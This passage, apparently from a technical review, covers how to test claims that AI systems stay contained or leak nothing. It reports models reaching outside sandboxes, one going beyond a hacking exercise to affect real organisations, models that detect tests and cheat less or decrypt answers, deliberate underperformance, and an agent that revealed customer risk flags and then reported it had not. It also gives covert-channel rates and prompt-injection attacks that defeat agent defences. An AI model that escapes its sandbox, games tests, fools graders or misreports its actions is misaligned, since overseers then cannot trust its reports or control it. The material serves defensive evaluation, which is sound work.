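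Faisal reports that the attempt rate also depends heavily on the instructions. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Describing the sandbox and listing six rules made each model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. When Anthropic combined these instructions with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios.

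Clear rules made the models attempt a bypass less often but didn't fix the holes in the sandboxes, so Faisal goes too far in concluding that such rules do more than any barrier. According to 杨, Anthropic says that these measures can't replace configuring and patching the sandbox properly, and that the Siren rates don't measure risk in real use.

Attempts can also show up in a test of something else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

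To measure a sandbox's strength, a developer should therefore tell the AI to break out and record how often it succeeds, as in the benchmark from AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* The developer needs a separate test, with realistic instructions, to measure how often the AI tries to escape without being told to. If the AI never escapes, the developer should report the number of escape attempts as well as the number of runs.

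### Models that recognise the test

The rate at which a model attempts a bypass in a test is useful only if the model would behave similarly outside the test, and current models often notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

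Recognizing a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a coding task that had real flaws in its scoring but wasn't designed as a trap. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate in an obvious trap may not carry over to ordinary tasks.

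The effect may also go the other way. In the Wired story, O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. That is plausible for hacking exercises, where a model that believes everything is simulated has less reason to hold back. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better after the Mythos 5 incident because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

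Measuring how often a model recognises a test doesn't show whether the test could have detected a bypass. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readouts of the model's internal activity to judge that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

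A cautious reader could discard the affected runs. If 43% of 1,000 clean runs provide no evidence, 570 are left, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%. Even this bound may be too low. The most tempting scenarios probably also look the most like tests, so the remaining runs may come from the less tempting ones.

A better check is to run the same scenarios with and without a line about testing, as peralice did. A large difference means the measured rate depends on what the model believes about its situation. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test without the line.

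Models could also underperform on purpose when told to break out, and planted bypasses help testers detect this too. If a strong model repeatedly misses an opening that a weaker model finds, testers should suspect that it isn't trying and shouldn't count its failures as evidence that the boundary works.

### Graders that miss bypasses

Even if the attack succeeds, the grader may not record the success. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, compared fixed rules with AI judges as graders in a program that tests web services for security flaws. They measured how many real flaws each grader recognised, and how often an attacker who wrote part of the web service's reply fooled the grader into confirming a flaw that wasn't there.

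| Grader | Real flaws recognised | Fooled by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 100% | 97% |
| Hardened rule | 18% | 0% |
| Most easily fooled AI judge | 97% | 29% |
| Least easily fooled AI judge | 61% | 0% |
| Majority vote of six AI judges | 55% | 6% |
| Original rule, then the six judges | 100% | 99% |

The original rule looked for telltale words, and an attacker could fool it by controlling about 2% of the reply (roughly six characters). To fool the AI judges, the attacker had to control a median of 50% (about 157 characters). The hardened rule accepted a flaw only on evidence the attacker couldn't write, or when two separate signs agreed. It missed most of the real flaws because they produced only one sign.

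In a report of zero bypasses, the concern is bypasses that the judge missed. If five bypasses occurred and the judge had an independent 18% chance of catching each, it would record zero 37% of the time. With a 55% chance of catching each, it would record zero 1.8% of the time. Running the same judge again would reveal little, because the judges gave the same verdict on repeat runs 94% to 100% of the time.

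The percentages may not apply elsewhere. The judges were fairly small open models, 84% of the evidence came from one application, and the test program's own rules determined which flaws counted as real. The original rule therefore scores 100% by construction, and the other figures in that column partly measure agreement with that rule.

The explanation for which graders can be fooled has stronger support. Fujiyama and Shamim found that it depends on whether the grader's decision uses material that the attacker can write. They predicted the outcome for 16 further rules before attacking them. Thirteen predictions were correct under their original assumptions about the attacker, and all 16 were correct after they allowed the attacker one more ability.

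Fujiyama and Shamim studied only faked successes, but a contained AI could hide a real success in the same way if the grader relies on the AI's own account. A grader for the email assistant should therefore search the mail server's record of outgoing messages and ignore the assistant's summary of what it sent. Fujiyama and Shamim also tried letting the hardened rule pass uncertain cases to a person. The rule missed no real flaws and was still never fooled, but people had to review 97% of the cases an attacker had tampered with.

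Nasr and colleagues warn that AI graders are open to the same kinds of attack as the models they judge. A search program can raise its score by fooling the grader, so the team checked all its attacks by hand. Checking recorded successes removes false ones, but it can't recover a bypass that the grader marked as a failure. To check for missed bypasses, someone has to read a sample of the failures, or add known successes to the log and see whether the grader catches them. If it catches 50 out of 50, its miss rate for successes of that kind is probably below 6%.

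A model's account of itself can also mislead human reviewers. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader look wrong, but the grader was right. The model had said its solutions used different numbers from the ones in its code.

A grader also can't detect a bypass in transcripts it never receives. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests with misconfigured internet access. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them.

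Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the four incidents already known and no others of similar or worse severity. Those four work much like planted bypasses. Finding all of them is encouraging, but with so few, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 47%. The scan's designers also knew about the four incidents in advance.

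### Systems that did nothing

An assistant won't leak the forecast if it never sends mail. Yin's warning and keyword filter kept agents from finishing ordinary tasks as well as hostile ones, and PIGuard did so to a lesser extent. Similarly, the hardened grading rule in Fujiyama and Shamim's comparison was never fooled, partly because it confirmed so little.

Testers should measure usefulness in the same run as security, with the same version and settings. Otherwise a vendor can measure security with the filter at its strictest and usefulness with it relaxed, and publish two good figures that no customer could get at the same time. Mixing harmless tasks with hostile ones also makes it harder for a model to tell which ones are the test. The report should include how often the assistant finished the user's task while an attack was in the mailbox, because a filter may let ordinary mail through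 but stop all work whenever it detects something suspicious.

When the system does nothing in some trials, fewer trials actually test it, which also weakens the result. Suppose the email assistant gave up before opening the hostile message in 300 of the developer's 400 trials. Only the other 100 tested whether it could resist the message, and for those the upper bound is 3%. That is too high to support the developer's prediction of less than 2% for an assistant that reads its mail.

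### Failures and checks

| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack never ran | No successes even without the boundary | Remove the boundary and repeat the attack; log what reached the system |
| The search was too weak | Testers miss planted bypasses | Plant bypasses of varying difficulty and report the share found |
| The AI never tried | Few attempts in the transcripts | Count attempts; separately, tell the AI to break out |
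| The AI recognised the test | Behaviour changes when the prompt mentions testing | Run the same scenarios with and without that line |
| The grader missed a bypass | Known successes come back as failures | Add known successes to the log; grade from records the attacker can't write |
| The system did nothing | Harmless tasks fail too | Measure completed tasks in the same run |

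## Measuring leakage when the claim is that nothing gets out

The email assistant's developer checked for leaks by searching outgoing mail for the forecast figure. Suppose the assistant never sends the figure, but refuses to discuss the budget in one wording when the forecast is a profit and in another when it is a loss. The search finds nothing, yet anyone who knows the pattern can tell from a single reply whether the company expects to lose money.

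### Three meanings of "zero leakage"

Often "zero leakage" means only that no secret string appears in the output. The assistant with two refusals meets that standard.

It fails a stricter condition called noninterference, which requires that changing only the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) traces the idea to Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so for them the probability of each observable result must be the same whatever the secret is.

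A system can also satisfy noninterference and fail the string test. If every email from the assistant included a list of all the numbers from 1 to 999, the list would contain the forecast figure, but readers would learn nothing about the forecast because the list would be the same for any forecast.

Full noninterference is too strict for most useful systems because it would block outputs people need, such as the finance director's budget summary, which depends on the forecast. Alpay and Alpay therefore compare only inputs that match in everything the policy allows the observer to learn. Systems that label and track data are designed to enforce a similar condition.

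The third meaning is that the system leaks fewer than a stated number of bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which any code can send information through it reliably. The choice between two refusals has a capacity of at most one bit per email. Under noninterference the capacity is zero, so "less than one bit per second" is a weaker claim, though often a more realistic one.

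### Covert and side channels

A covert channel lets a program pass information in a way the security policy forbids. Some work through storage, where one program changes something that another can read. Others work through timing, where one program varies its use of a shared resource and another detects the change in response time.

A side channel can leak information without anyone intending to send it. If the assistant takes longer to answer when the mailbox contains a long confidential report, the delay reveals something about the report.

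A contained AI that is trying to get information out, or following planted instructions, can agree on a code with someone outside, so a tester looking for covert channels has to assume the most efficient code. For a side channel, where the leak is unintentional, the tester can measure what the system reveals during ordinary work.

The amounts per message are small but not negligible. If an observer can distinguish 16 reply lengths, the length of a reply can carry up to four bits. If the AI can take five actions in any order, there are 120 possible orders, so the order can carry up to 6.9 bits.

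Noise reduces the capacity. Suppose the AI replies quickly to signal 0 and slowly to signal 1, and network delays make the observer misread 10% of the replies at random. The capacity per reply is

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and e is the error rate. With e = 0.1, that is 0.53 bits. At one reply every five seconds, the channel carries about 0.1 bit per second.

### How much a slow channel can leak

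Whether a leakage rate is acceptable depends on the size of the secret and how long the channel stays open. A channel that leaks 0.1 bit per second can transmit a 128-bit encryption key in about 21 minutes.

| Rate | Profit or loss (1 bit) | 128-bit key | Model weights (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bit per second | 10 seconds | 21 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 1 second | 2 minutes | 250,000 years |
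| 100 bits per second | 0.01 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 2,500 years |

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, set a precedent for stating such limits. It classed a covert channel above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. It tolerated slow channels because closing them often makes the system slower for its legitimate users.

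Under this guidance, a channel that leaks an encryption key in 21 minutes would usually be acceptable. A developer who wants to protect keys needs a much lower limit or must change the keys often. Even the Orange Book's "high" rate would be slow enough to protect model weights.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, which the National Computer Security Center wrote for vendors and evaluators, refers readers to standard information theory for estimating how fast covert channels can leak information. But an estimate covers only the channels somebody has thought of, which is the problem Lampson raised in 1973.

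### Testing for a difference

A distinguishing test can find a leak without the tester knowing which channel carries it. The tester runs the system many times with secret A and many times with secret B, keeping everything else the same. A guesser then tries to tell from each output which secret was present. The true-positive rate is how often the guesser says "A" when the secret is A, and the false-positive rate is how often it says "A" when the secret is B.

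Under noninterference, the two rates are equal for every possible guesser, so a gap too large to be chance shows a leak. Finding no gap doesn't rule out a leak, because a better guesser might have detected one.

Researchers have developed this kind of test furthest for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a computation's output can depend on any one person's record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible outputs,

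P(M(D′) is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) is in A) + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing the record barely changes the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the output doesn't depend on the record, which is noninterference for that record.

Now let A be the outputs that make the guesser say "the record is there". The inequality becomes a limit on the guesser, and rearranging it gives

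ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate].

Suppose a developer claims ε = 1, and take δ as zero. A guesser with a false-positive rate of 1% could then have a true-positive rate of at most 2.7%. If a guesser has a true-positive rate of at least 30% and a false-positive rate of at most 1%, ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so the claim is false.

The words "at least" and "at most" are necessary because the rates come from a limited number of runs. An auditor who ran the algorithm 1,000 times on each dataset and got 335 true positives and 3 false positives could state both limits with 95% confidence overall.

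The number of runs also limits how much leakage an audit can demonstrate. With 100 runs on each dataset, even a perfect guesser can show only that ε is at least 3.3, at the same confidence. An audit of that size therefore could not refute a claim that ε = 4, even if the algorithm published the secret record in full. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, the limit is 5.6.

### An audit that found a bug

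*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to Backpropagation Clipping, a published way of training neural networks privately. Its developers had released code and claimed ε = 0.21 with δ = 0.00001 for a network that recognises handwritten digits.

The auditors trained 100,000 networks on the standard digit dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They flagged a network as trained with the image if its error on that image was below a threshold. This flagged 4,922 of the networks trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

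The ratio of the two rates revealed the leak because the guesser was rarely wrong when it said the image was present. A developer who measured only average accuracy might have concluded that the training was private, since the guesser was right just 52.4% of the time overall, barely better than tossing a coin.

The cause was a programming error that made the added noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size (the number of examples the network processes at once). Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other private-training code. They also calculated that 1,000 networks would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

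Before the main test, the researchers tried 25 images and chose the one that gave the strongest attack. They discarded all the networks from that search and trained new ones. If the chosen image had not exposed a leak, the claim would still have been unconfirmed, because a differential privacy guarantee must hold for every possible record.

A test that averages over many records can miss a serious leak. If a guesser can always identify one person in a thousand but does no better than chance on the rest, the average success rate is barely above chance. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr criticize such tests more broadly in their 2024 paper *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading*.

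### Current audits

Auditors now build much of this procedure into their methods. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) chooses the guessing rule on one set of runs and tests it on a new set. Without that separation, an auditor could report a leak that doesn't exist. If an auditor tries 20 independent rules on a system that leaks nothing, and each rule has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

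*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) applies the formula in both directions, so a guesser that almost never misses a record that is present can also prove a leak, even if it often reports absent records as present. The audit tests protection for all of one user's data, a stronger guarantee than protection for a single record.

An audit gives a lower limit on ε, and a proof gives an upper limit. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) examines the gap between these limits for DP-SGD, the most common private training method, which caps each example's influence and adds random noise. The proven limit is often fairly large for useful models, so developers would like to believe that the real leakage is much smaller. A low audited value may mean that it is, or only that the audit used a weak attack.

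If the lower limit doesn't exceed the claimed ε, *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* treats the result as inconclusive, never as proof of privacy.

Another limitation is that nobody can train a large language model 200,000 times. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed an auditing method that needs only one training run, and *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines how much such an audit can establish. Testing an agent is easier, because testers can rerun the finished system with different secrets without retraining it.

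### Paired runs with AI agents

Alpay and Alpay applied paired runs to agents. In one test, an assistant serves several companies, and a user from one of them asks for a summary. The retrieved material includes another company's record, with a unique marker as the secret and a planted instruction to reveal it. The control run has the same request and permitted material but no secret or planted instruction. They measure leakage by subtracting how often the marker appears in the control runs from how often it appears in the attacked runs.

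They also recorded whether the marker was still in the text when it reached the model. The results below combine eight cases on each of two small open models.

| Defence | Runs that leaked the marker | Marker removed before the model saw it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 16 | Never |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 9 of 16 | Never |
| Pattern filter | 2 of 16 | Never |
| Tool restrictions | 3 of 16 | Never |
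| Removing other companies' records | 0 of 16 | Always |
| Combined defences | 0 of 16 | Always |

The second column is more informative than the counts. Finding no leaks in 16 runs is consistent with a leak rate of up to 17%, even if the runs are independent. Removing the record is still a good defence if the ownership labels are correct, because a model that never received a marker can only produce it by guessing. Delimiters are only an instruction to the model to treat the text as data. They appeared to make the leak worse, although the sample is too small to be sure.

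In another test, Alpay and Alpay planted an instruction in a document and checked whether the model followed it. The attack never worked even on the undefended models, so the zeros for most of the defences don't show whether those defences work.

The benchmark leaves out disguised secrets and attackers who adapt over several turns. Its grader looks for the exact marker, so it would miss a paraphrase. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a zero from this grader doesn't mean the output contains no information about the secret. The control runs contain no secret, so they can't show whether the agent would have revealed one without being attacked.

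### What an attacker can recover

An agent has more outputs than its final answer. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for leaks through answers, the details an agent passes to its tools, and the tool results it repeats to the user. They used five commercial models and, in the main tests, 30 attack queries per run.

When the secrets were records in the agent's memory, every query extracted all the records the agent had retrieved for it. When the secrets were in a small document store, 80% to 98% of queries extracted something, but at most 21% extracted everything retrieved. Reporting only complete extractions would have made that system look much safer than it was.

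The result would also have depended on the wording of the attack. GPT-4o never revealed everything it had retrieved from the document store when given the main attack prompts, but it did so 92% of the time when a simpler prompt asked it to dump the contents.

Huang and colleagues then read 200 outputs by hand and found that 100 contained information an attacker could use. The exact-match grader had missed 12 of those 100. The missed outputs paraphrased part of the secret. That miss rate may not apply to other systems.

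They also varied the search budget. For three combinations of system and model, the success rates were almost the same with 10, 20, 30 and 50 queries. In the document test, about 98% of queries extracted something at every budget. But these are averages per query, and an average can stay level while the total keeps growing. In one of the memory tests, 30 queries extracted 55 of the 200 stored records, and more queries could well have extracted others. The document store held only five documents, so there was soon little left to find. The stable rates therefore don't show that a persistent attacker gains nothing from a larger budget.

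Allowing two retries instead of one raised the rate of complete extraction from 21% to 36% in the document test but lowered it from 100% to 81% in one of the tool tests.

### Leaks with no attacker

In Huang and colleagues' tool tests, leakage fell to between 0% and 7% of queries when the prompts no longer asked for the secret. But in 2026 the safety institutes of Singapore and Korea found that agents can still leak data in ordinary use. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports the institutes' joint test of three agents on 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks. Nobody planted instructions or tried to break in, although one simulated customer was told to be pushy.

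Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each agent. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, task set and institute. A run could fail by doing the task badly or by reading data it didn't need, so these figures aren't leak rates. The share of runs that met every safety criterion ranged from 36.5% to 100%.

In one task, a pushy customer wanted an update on a delayed laptop and asked who supplied it and at what price. In Singapore's runs, two of the agents completed this task correctly every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. In another task, an agent noted that it must not tell a customer about the internal risk flags on their account. It then listed the flags in a message to the customer and later reported that it had not revealed them. A grader that relied on the agent's report would have recorded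 no leak.

The automatic grader therefore read the agents' tool calls as well as their replies. It also marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never reached the risky step. Baek and colleagues left those criteria out of the safety score and reported their frequency, which ranged from 0% to 19.1%. One agent had to summarise a list of software issues without the sensitive details, but it read only the titles. The grader counted this as safe handling, while a human reviewer said the case had not tested whether the agent could remove sensitive details.

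The two institutes' results also differed. On the tasks Singapore designed, one agent was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. It was fully safe in 60 and 59 runs out of 60, so most of the difference came from how well it did the tasks. A leak rate measured in one test system may still not carry over exactly to another, let alone to a customer's office.

### A leak test for the email assistant

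The email assistant's developer could prepare two mailboxes that are identical except that one contains a forecast of a profit and the other a forecast of a loss. To cover both ordinary leaks and attacks, testers would send both mailboxes the same mix of harmless and hostile messages. They would record everything a stranger could observe: whether a reply came, and the wording, length, timing and order of replies. A program would be trained on half of the runs to guess the forecast, then tested on the other half.

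If the program beats chance on the harmless messages, the assistant leaks even without an attacker. If it does so only on the hostile ones, the leak depends on the attack. To check the program, the developer could deliberately give the assistant a habit of using two different refusals, a pattern that a string search would miss.

Suppose the program is right in 200 of 400 new runs, the rate expected by chance. The 95% upper bound on its accuracy is about 54%. At that accuracy, roughly one bit could still leak per 200 replies if errors were equally common in both directions. A better guessing program might extract more, and so might someone who had agreed on a code with the assistant in advance.

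## Testing guarantees that rest on design or formal proof

Some developers would claim that no email, however cleverly written, can make the email assistant send the forecast to a stranger. No leak test can support a claim that strong, so the support has to come from the assistant's design. Attacks are still useful, but the tester has to aim them somewhere else.

### The form of the guarantee

If the trusted parts work and the specification is right, a proof of containment guarantees that no forbidden event can happen. The specification is the exact statement that the developer proves, such as "no message to an outside address contains anything derived from a confidential email".

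*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted parts into formal models of components (such as the processor), components without a formal model (such as the operating system), and the tools that check the proof. An error in any of these can let the forecast out even if every step of the argument is sound. An error in the specification can too. If the developer forgot that calendar invitations also leave the company, the statement about messages may be true and the forecast may still leave in an invitation.

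The same conditional implies that if the forbidden event happens, at least one assumption is false, so testers can focus their search on the assumptions. An attack that leaves every assumption intact must fail, so a tester would learn very little from a million emails of a kind the proof already covers.

Suppose a guarantee rests on ten assumptions, and a reviewer thinks each is at least 99% likely to hold. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. A tester might reduce that chance by checking the most doubtful assumption, but not by running attacks that are consistent with all ten.

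### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, an agent design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the latest messages about the budget and send the summary to the finance director.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the summary to the director.
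2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the fetched messages in a variable. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no tools, so a hostile instruction in a message can change the summary but can't send anything.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the restrictions on the messages.
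5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) separates the guarantee into two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means the agent can only follow a plan that comes from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. The second part, the policy check, limits which data may go into each step.

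Nasr and colleagues did not test plan-first designs such as CaMeL, and the attacker that *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains by reinforcement learning does not work against them. That paper criticizes these designs for giving up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### What CaMeL doesn't guarantee

CaMeL enforces the policy it is given. If that policy allows confidential mail to go to any employee, a forecast meant only for the board can reach other employees even when CaMeL works correctly.

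Its developers also exclude harm that consists only of text. A hostile message could make the quarantined model report a loss where the figures show a profit, and the program would deliver the false summary to the right person. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* predicts that this gap will matter more as people act on more text written by agents. The developers also demonstrated two side-channel attacks on their own system.

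Another assumption is that the user's request is trustworthy, which is false if somebody tricks the user into pasting in hostile text. Some requests also depend on untrusted content, such as "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar". CaMeL can prompt the user to approve the action, but an attacker can try to mislead the user, and people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

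With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

### What a benchmark zero adds

CaMeL blocked every AgentDojo attack that fell within CaMeL's threat model. Any correct implementation would get this result, because the planning model never reads the injected instructions. The test was still worth running, since a single successful attack would have exposed a mistake in the code. But it tests only the code, and provides almost no evidence about whether the policies are right or what other kinds of attack could do.

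With recent models, AgentDojo may not even be a good test of the code. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's 935 injected instructions against an agent using GPT-5.2, and only 0.2% succeeded with no added defence. Similarly, AgentDojo's template never worked on GPT-5 Mini.

They then wrote 108 attacks of another kind, in which the planted text imitates information the agent has reason to trust, such as a sender's name. The agent still does the user's task but uses the attacker's data. Results differed greatly between settings of the same design.

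| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Why they got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | No boundary |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | The plan stayed intact, but the quarantined model extracted false values |
| CaMeL, normal tracking | 23.1% | A bug dropped the "untrusted" label from some values |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | 0% | None did |
| Progent | 22.2% | The rules allowed the altered actions |

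None of these results contradicts CaMeL's guarantee. Without policies, the design protects only the plan, and the attacks did not change the plan. With normal tracking, the fault was in the trusted code that carries labels from one value to the next. Choi and colleagues reported it to the developers as an implementation bug. AgentDojo's own attacks had not revealed it.

Strict tracking also follows indirect influences, such as a value that decides which branch runs. None of the 108 attacks succeeded against it. If the attacks were independent, that result would give an upper bound of 2.7% on the success rate, but they all use the same basic trick, so the effective number is smaller. Most of the confidence in this setting comes from the design, and the test checks that the labels arrived. The agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without a defence. Choi and colleagues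 had extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user, which may account for some of the loss.

### Secure agents in an insecure team

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it doesn't hold when agents delegate work to each other. They built a team of three CaMeL agents: one that reads a database, one that sends messages and one that coordinates the other two. Text planted in the database made the team send private data about job applicants to an outsider.

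The first two agents to handle the planted text correctly treated it as untrusted. The coordinator then included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator as its user and so trusts the whole request. Each agent kept to a plan based on input it considered trusted, but the messaging agent's input was not trustworthy. The agents ran without data policies. A rule about recipients might have stopped this theft, but not the change of plan that led to it.

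Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue that, under a mild assumption about what users may ask for, any team of this kind violates control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted values between agents separately from instructions, so no planning model reads those values.

Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL does not guarantee that the team is protected. The researchers found a counterexample by looking at what each agent assumes about its user. Their benchmark results alone would have made separate protection look nearly good enough: attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against agents without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

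A small test can be convincing when the argument behind it is good. In another experiment, an attack that needed to change one agent's plan failed in all five attempts against CaMeL. Five failures in five attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence), so nearly all the evidence comes from the explanation that the untrusted data never reached the model that makes the plan.

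### Labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES. Its planning model selects each step after receiving the results of earlier ones, so it doesn't have to commit to a whole program in advance. Labels limit what it may do next.

Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one document, and Ben, Chen and Dee another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. Before an action with consequences, ordinary code checks that the decision to take it came from trusted data. Before sending information, the code checks that every recipient is a permitted reader.

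FIDES stores untrusted content in variables and shows the planning model only their names, because a single hostile email in that model's context would make every later decision untrusted. The planning model can query a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit from the untrusted text, and a policy may allow that much influence. This is a sensible compromise, but ten such answers together are enough to select one of 1,024 options.

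Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that protected data can't flow directly into places where an adversary can see it. An adversary may still learn something from which tools the agent calls, or in what order, and their model doesn't cover timing. A stronger property, noninterference, would rule out leaks through tool choice and order in their model, but they judged it too restrictive because it would forbid most calls to publicly visible tools after the agent has read anything secret.

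FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks got through every planner, including FIDES, when there were no policy checks. This comparison makes FIDES's result more informative than CaMeL's result on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Its extra machinery made it perform 6.3% worse than the basic planner when the checks were off.

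The labels are the obvious place to look for failures. *Adaptive Evaluation* points out that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A single attachment reader that returns unlabelled text would therefore undo the guarantee, even without a clever attack on the model. A tester could put a harmless marker into every source the assistant reads and check that the right label is still attached when the marker reaches a tool call.

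### An adaptive attack on Progent

Progent's rules are explicit, but in its default setup a language model writes and updates them. *Adaptive Evaluation*, a paper from LaunchSafe, targeted that model because it is the only learned part of the boundary. The attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that already had permission. On a small open model, it succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent and 25.8% of the time with no defence.

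LaunchSafe develops security tools of this kind, but its researchers acknowledge the result's limits. They tried only one adaptive template, and the wording that made the action look routine may also have made the agent less inclined to take it. In one of the three applications, no attack worked even without Progent. Task completion fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

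Ma and colleagues partly support the result. Of the five defences that stopped almost all their static attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent wasn't weakened by their adaptive attacker. Yet 22.2% of Choi and colleagues' attacks got past Progent, on a stronger underlying model. Progent held up when attackers searched harder for ways to inject instructions, but did much worse against false data that led to actions its rules allowed. Testers of a programmed boundary should probably spend more time checking its rules for harmful actions they allow than rewording emails.

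### Random testing of a proved compiler

Software engineers have been trying to break programs that have been proved correct for longer. A well-studied case is CompCert, a C compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the source code requires if compilation succeeds and the source avoids operations that C leaves undefined.

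By 2011, researchers had spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, which writes random C programs, and had reported 325 bugs. They found bugs in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, which had been partly proved correct. Six of CompCert's bugs silently produced wrong code, and all six were in its front end, which the proof didn't yet cover. Two more came from its formal model of one processor, which the proof assumed was correct but which left out a limit on the size of a number. Another tool caught the bad output from those two.

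About six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no wrong code from CompCert's proved optimising stages, where other compilers had many bugs. The testing also showed where more proof was needed, and CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to part of the front end.

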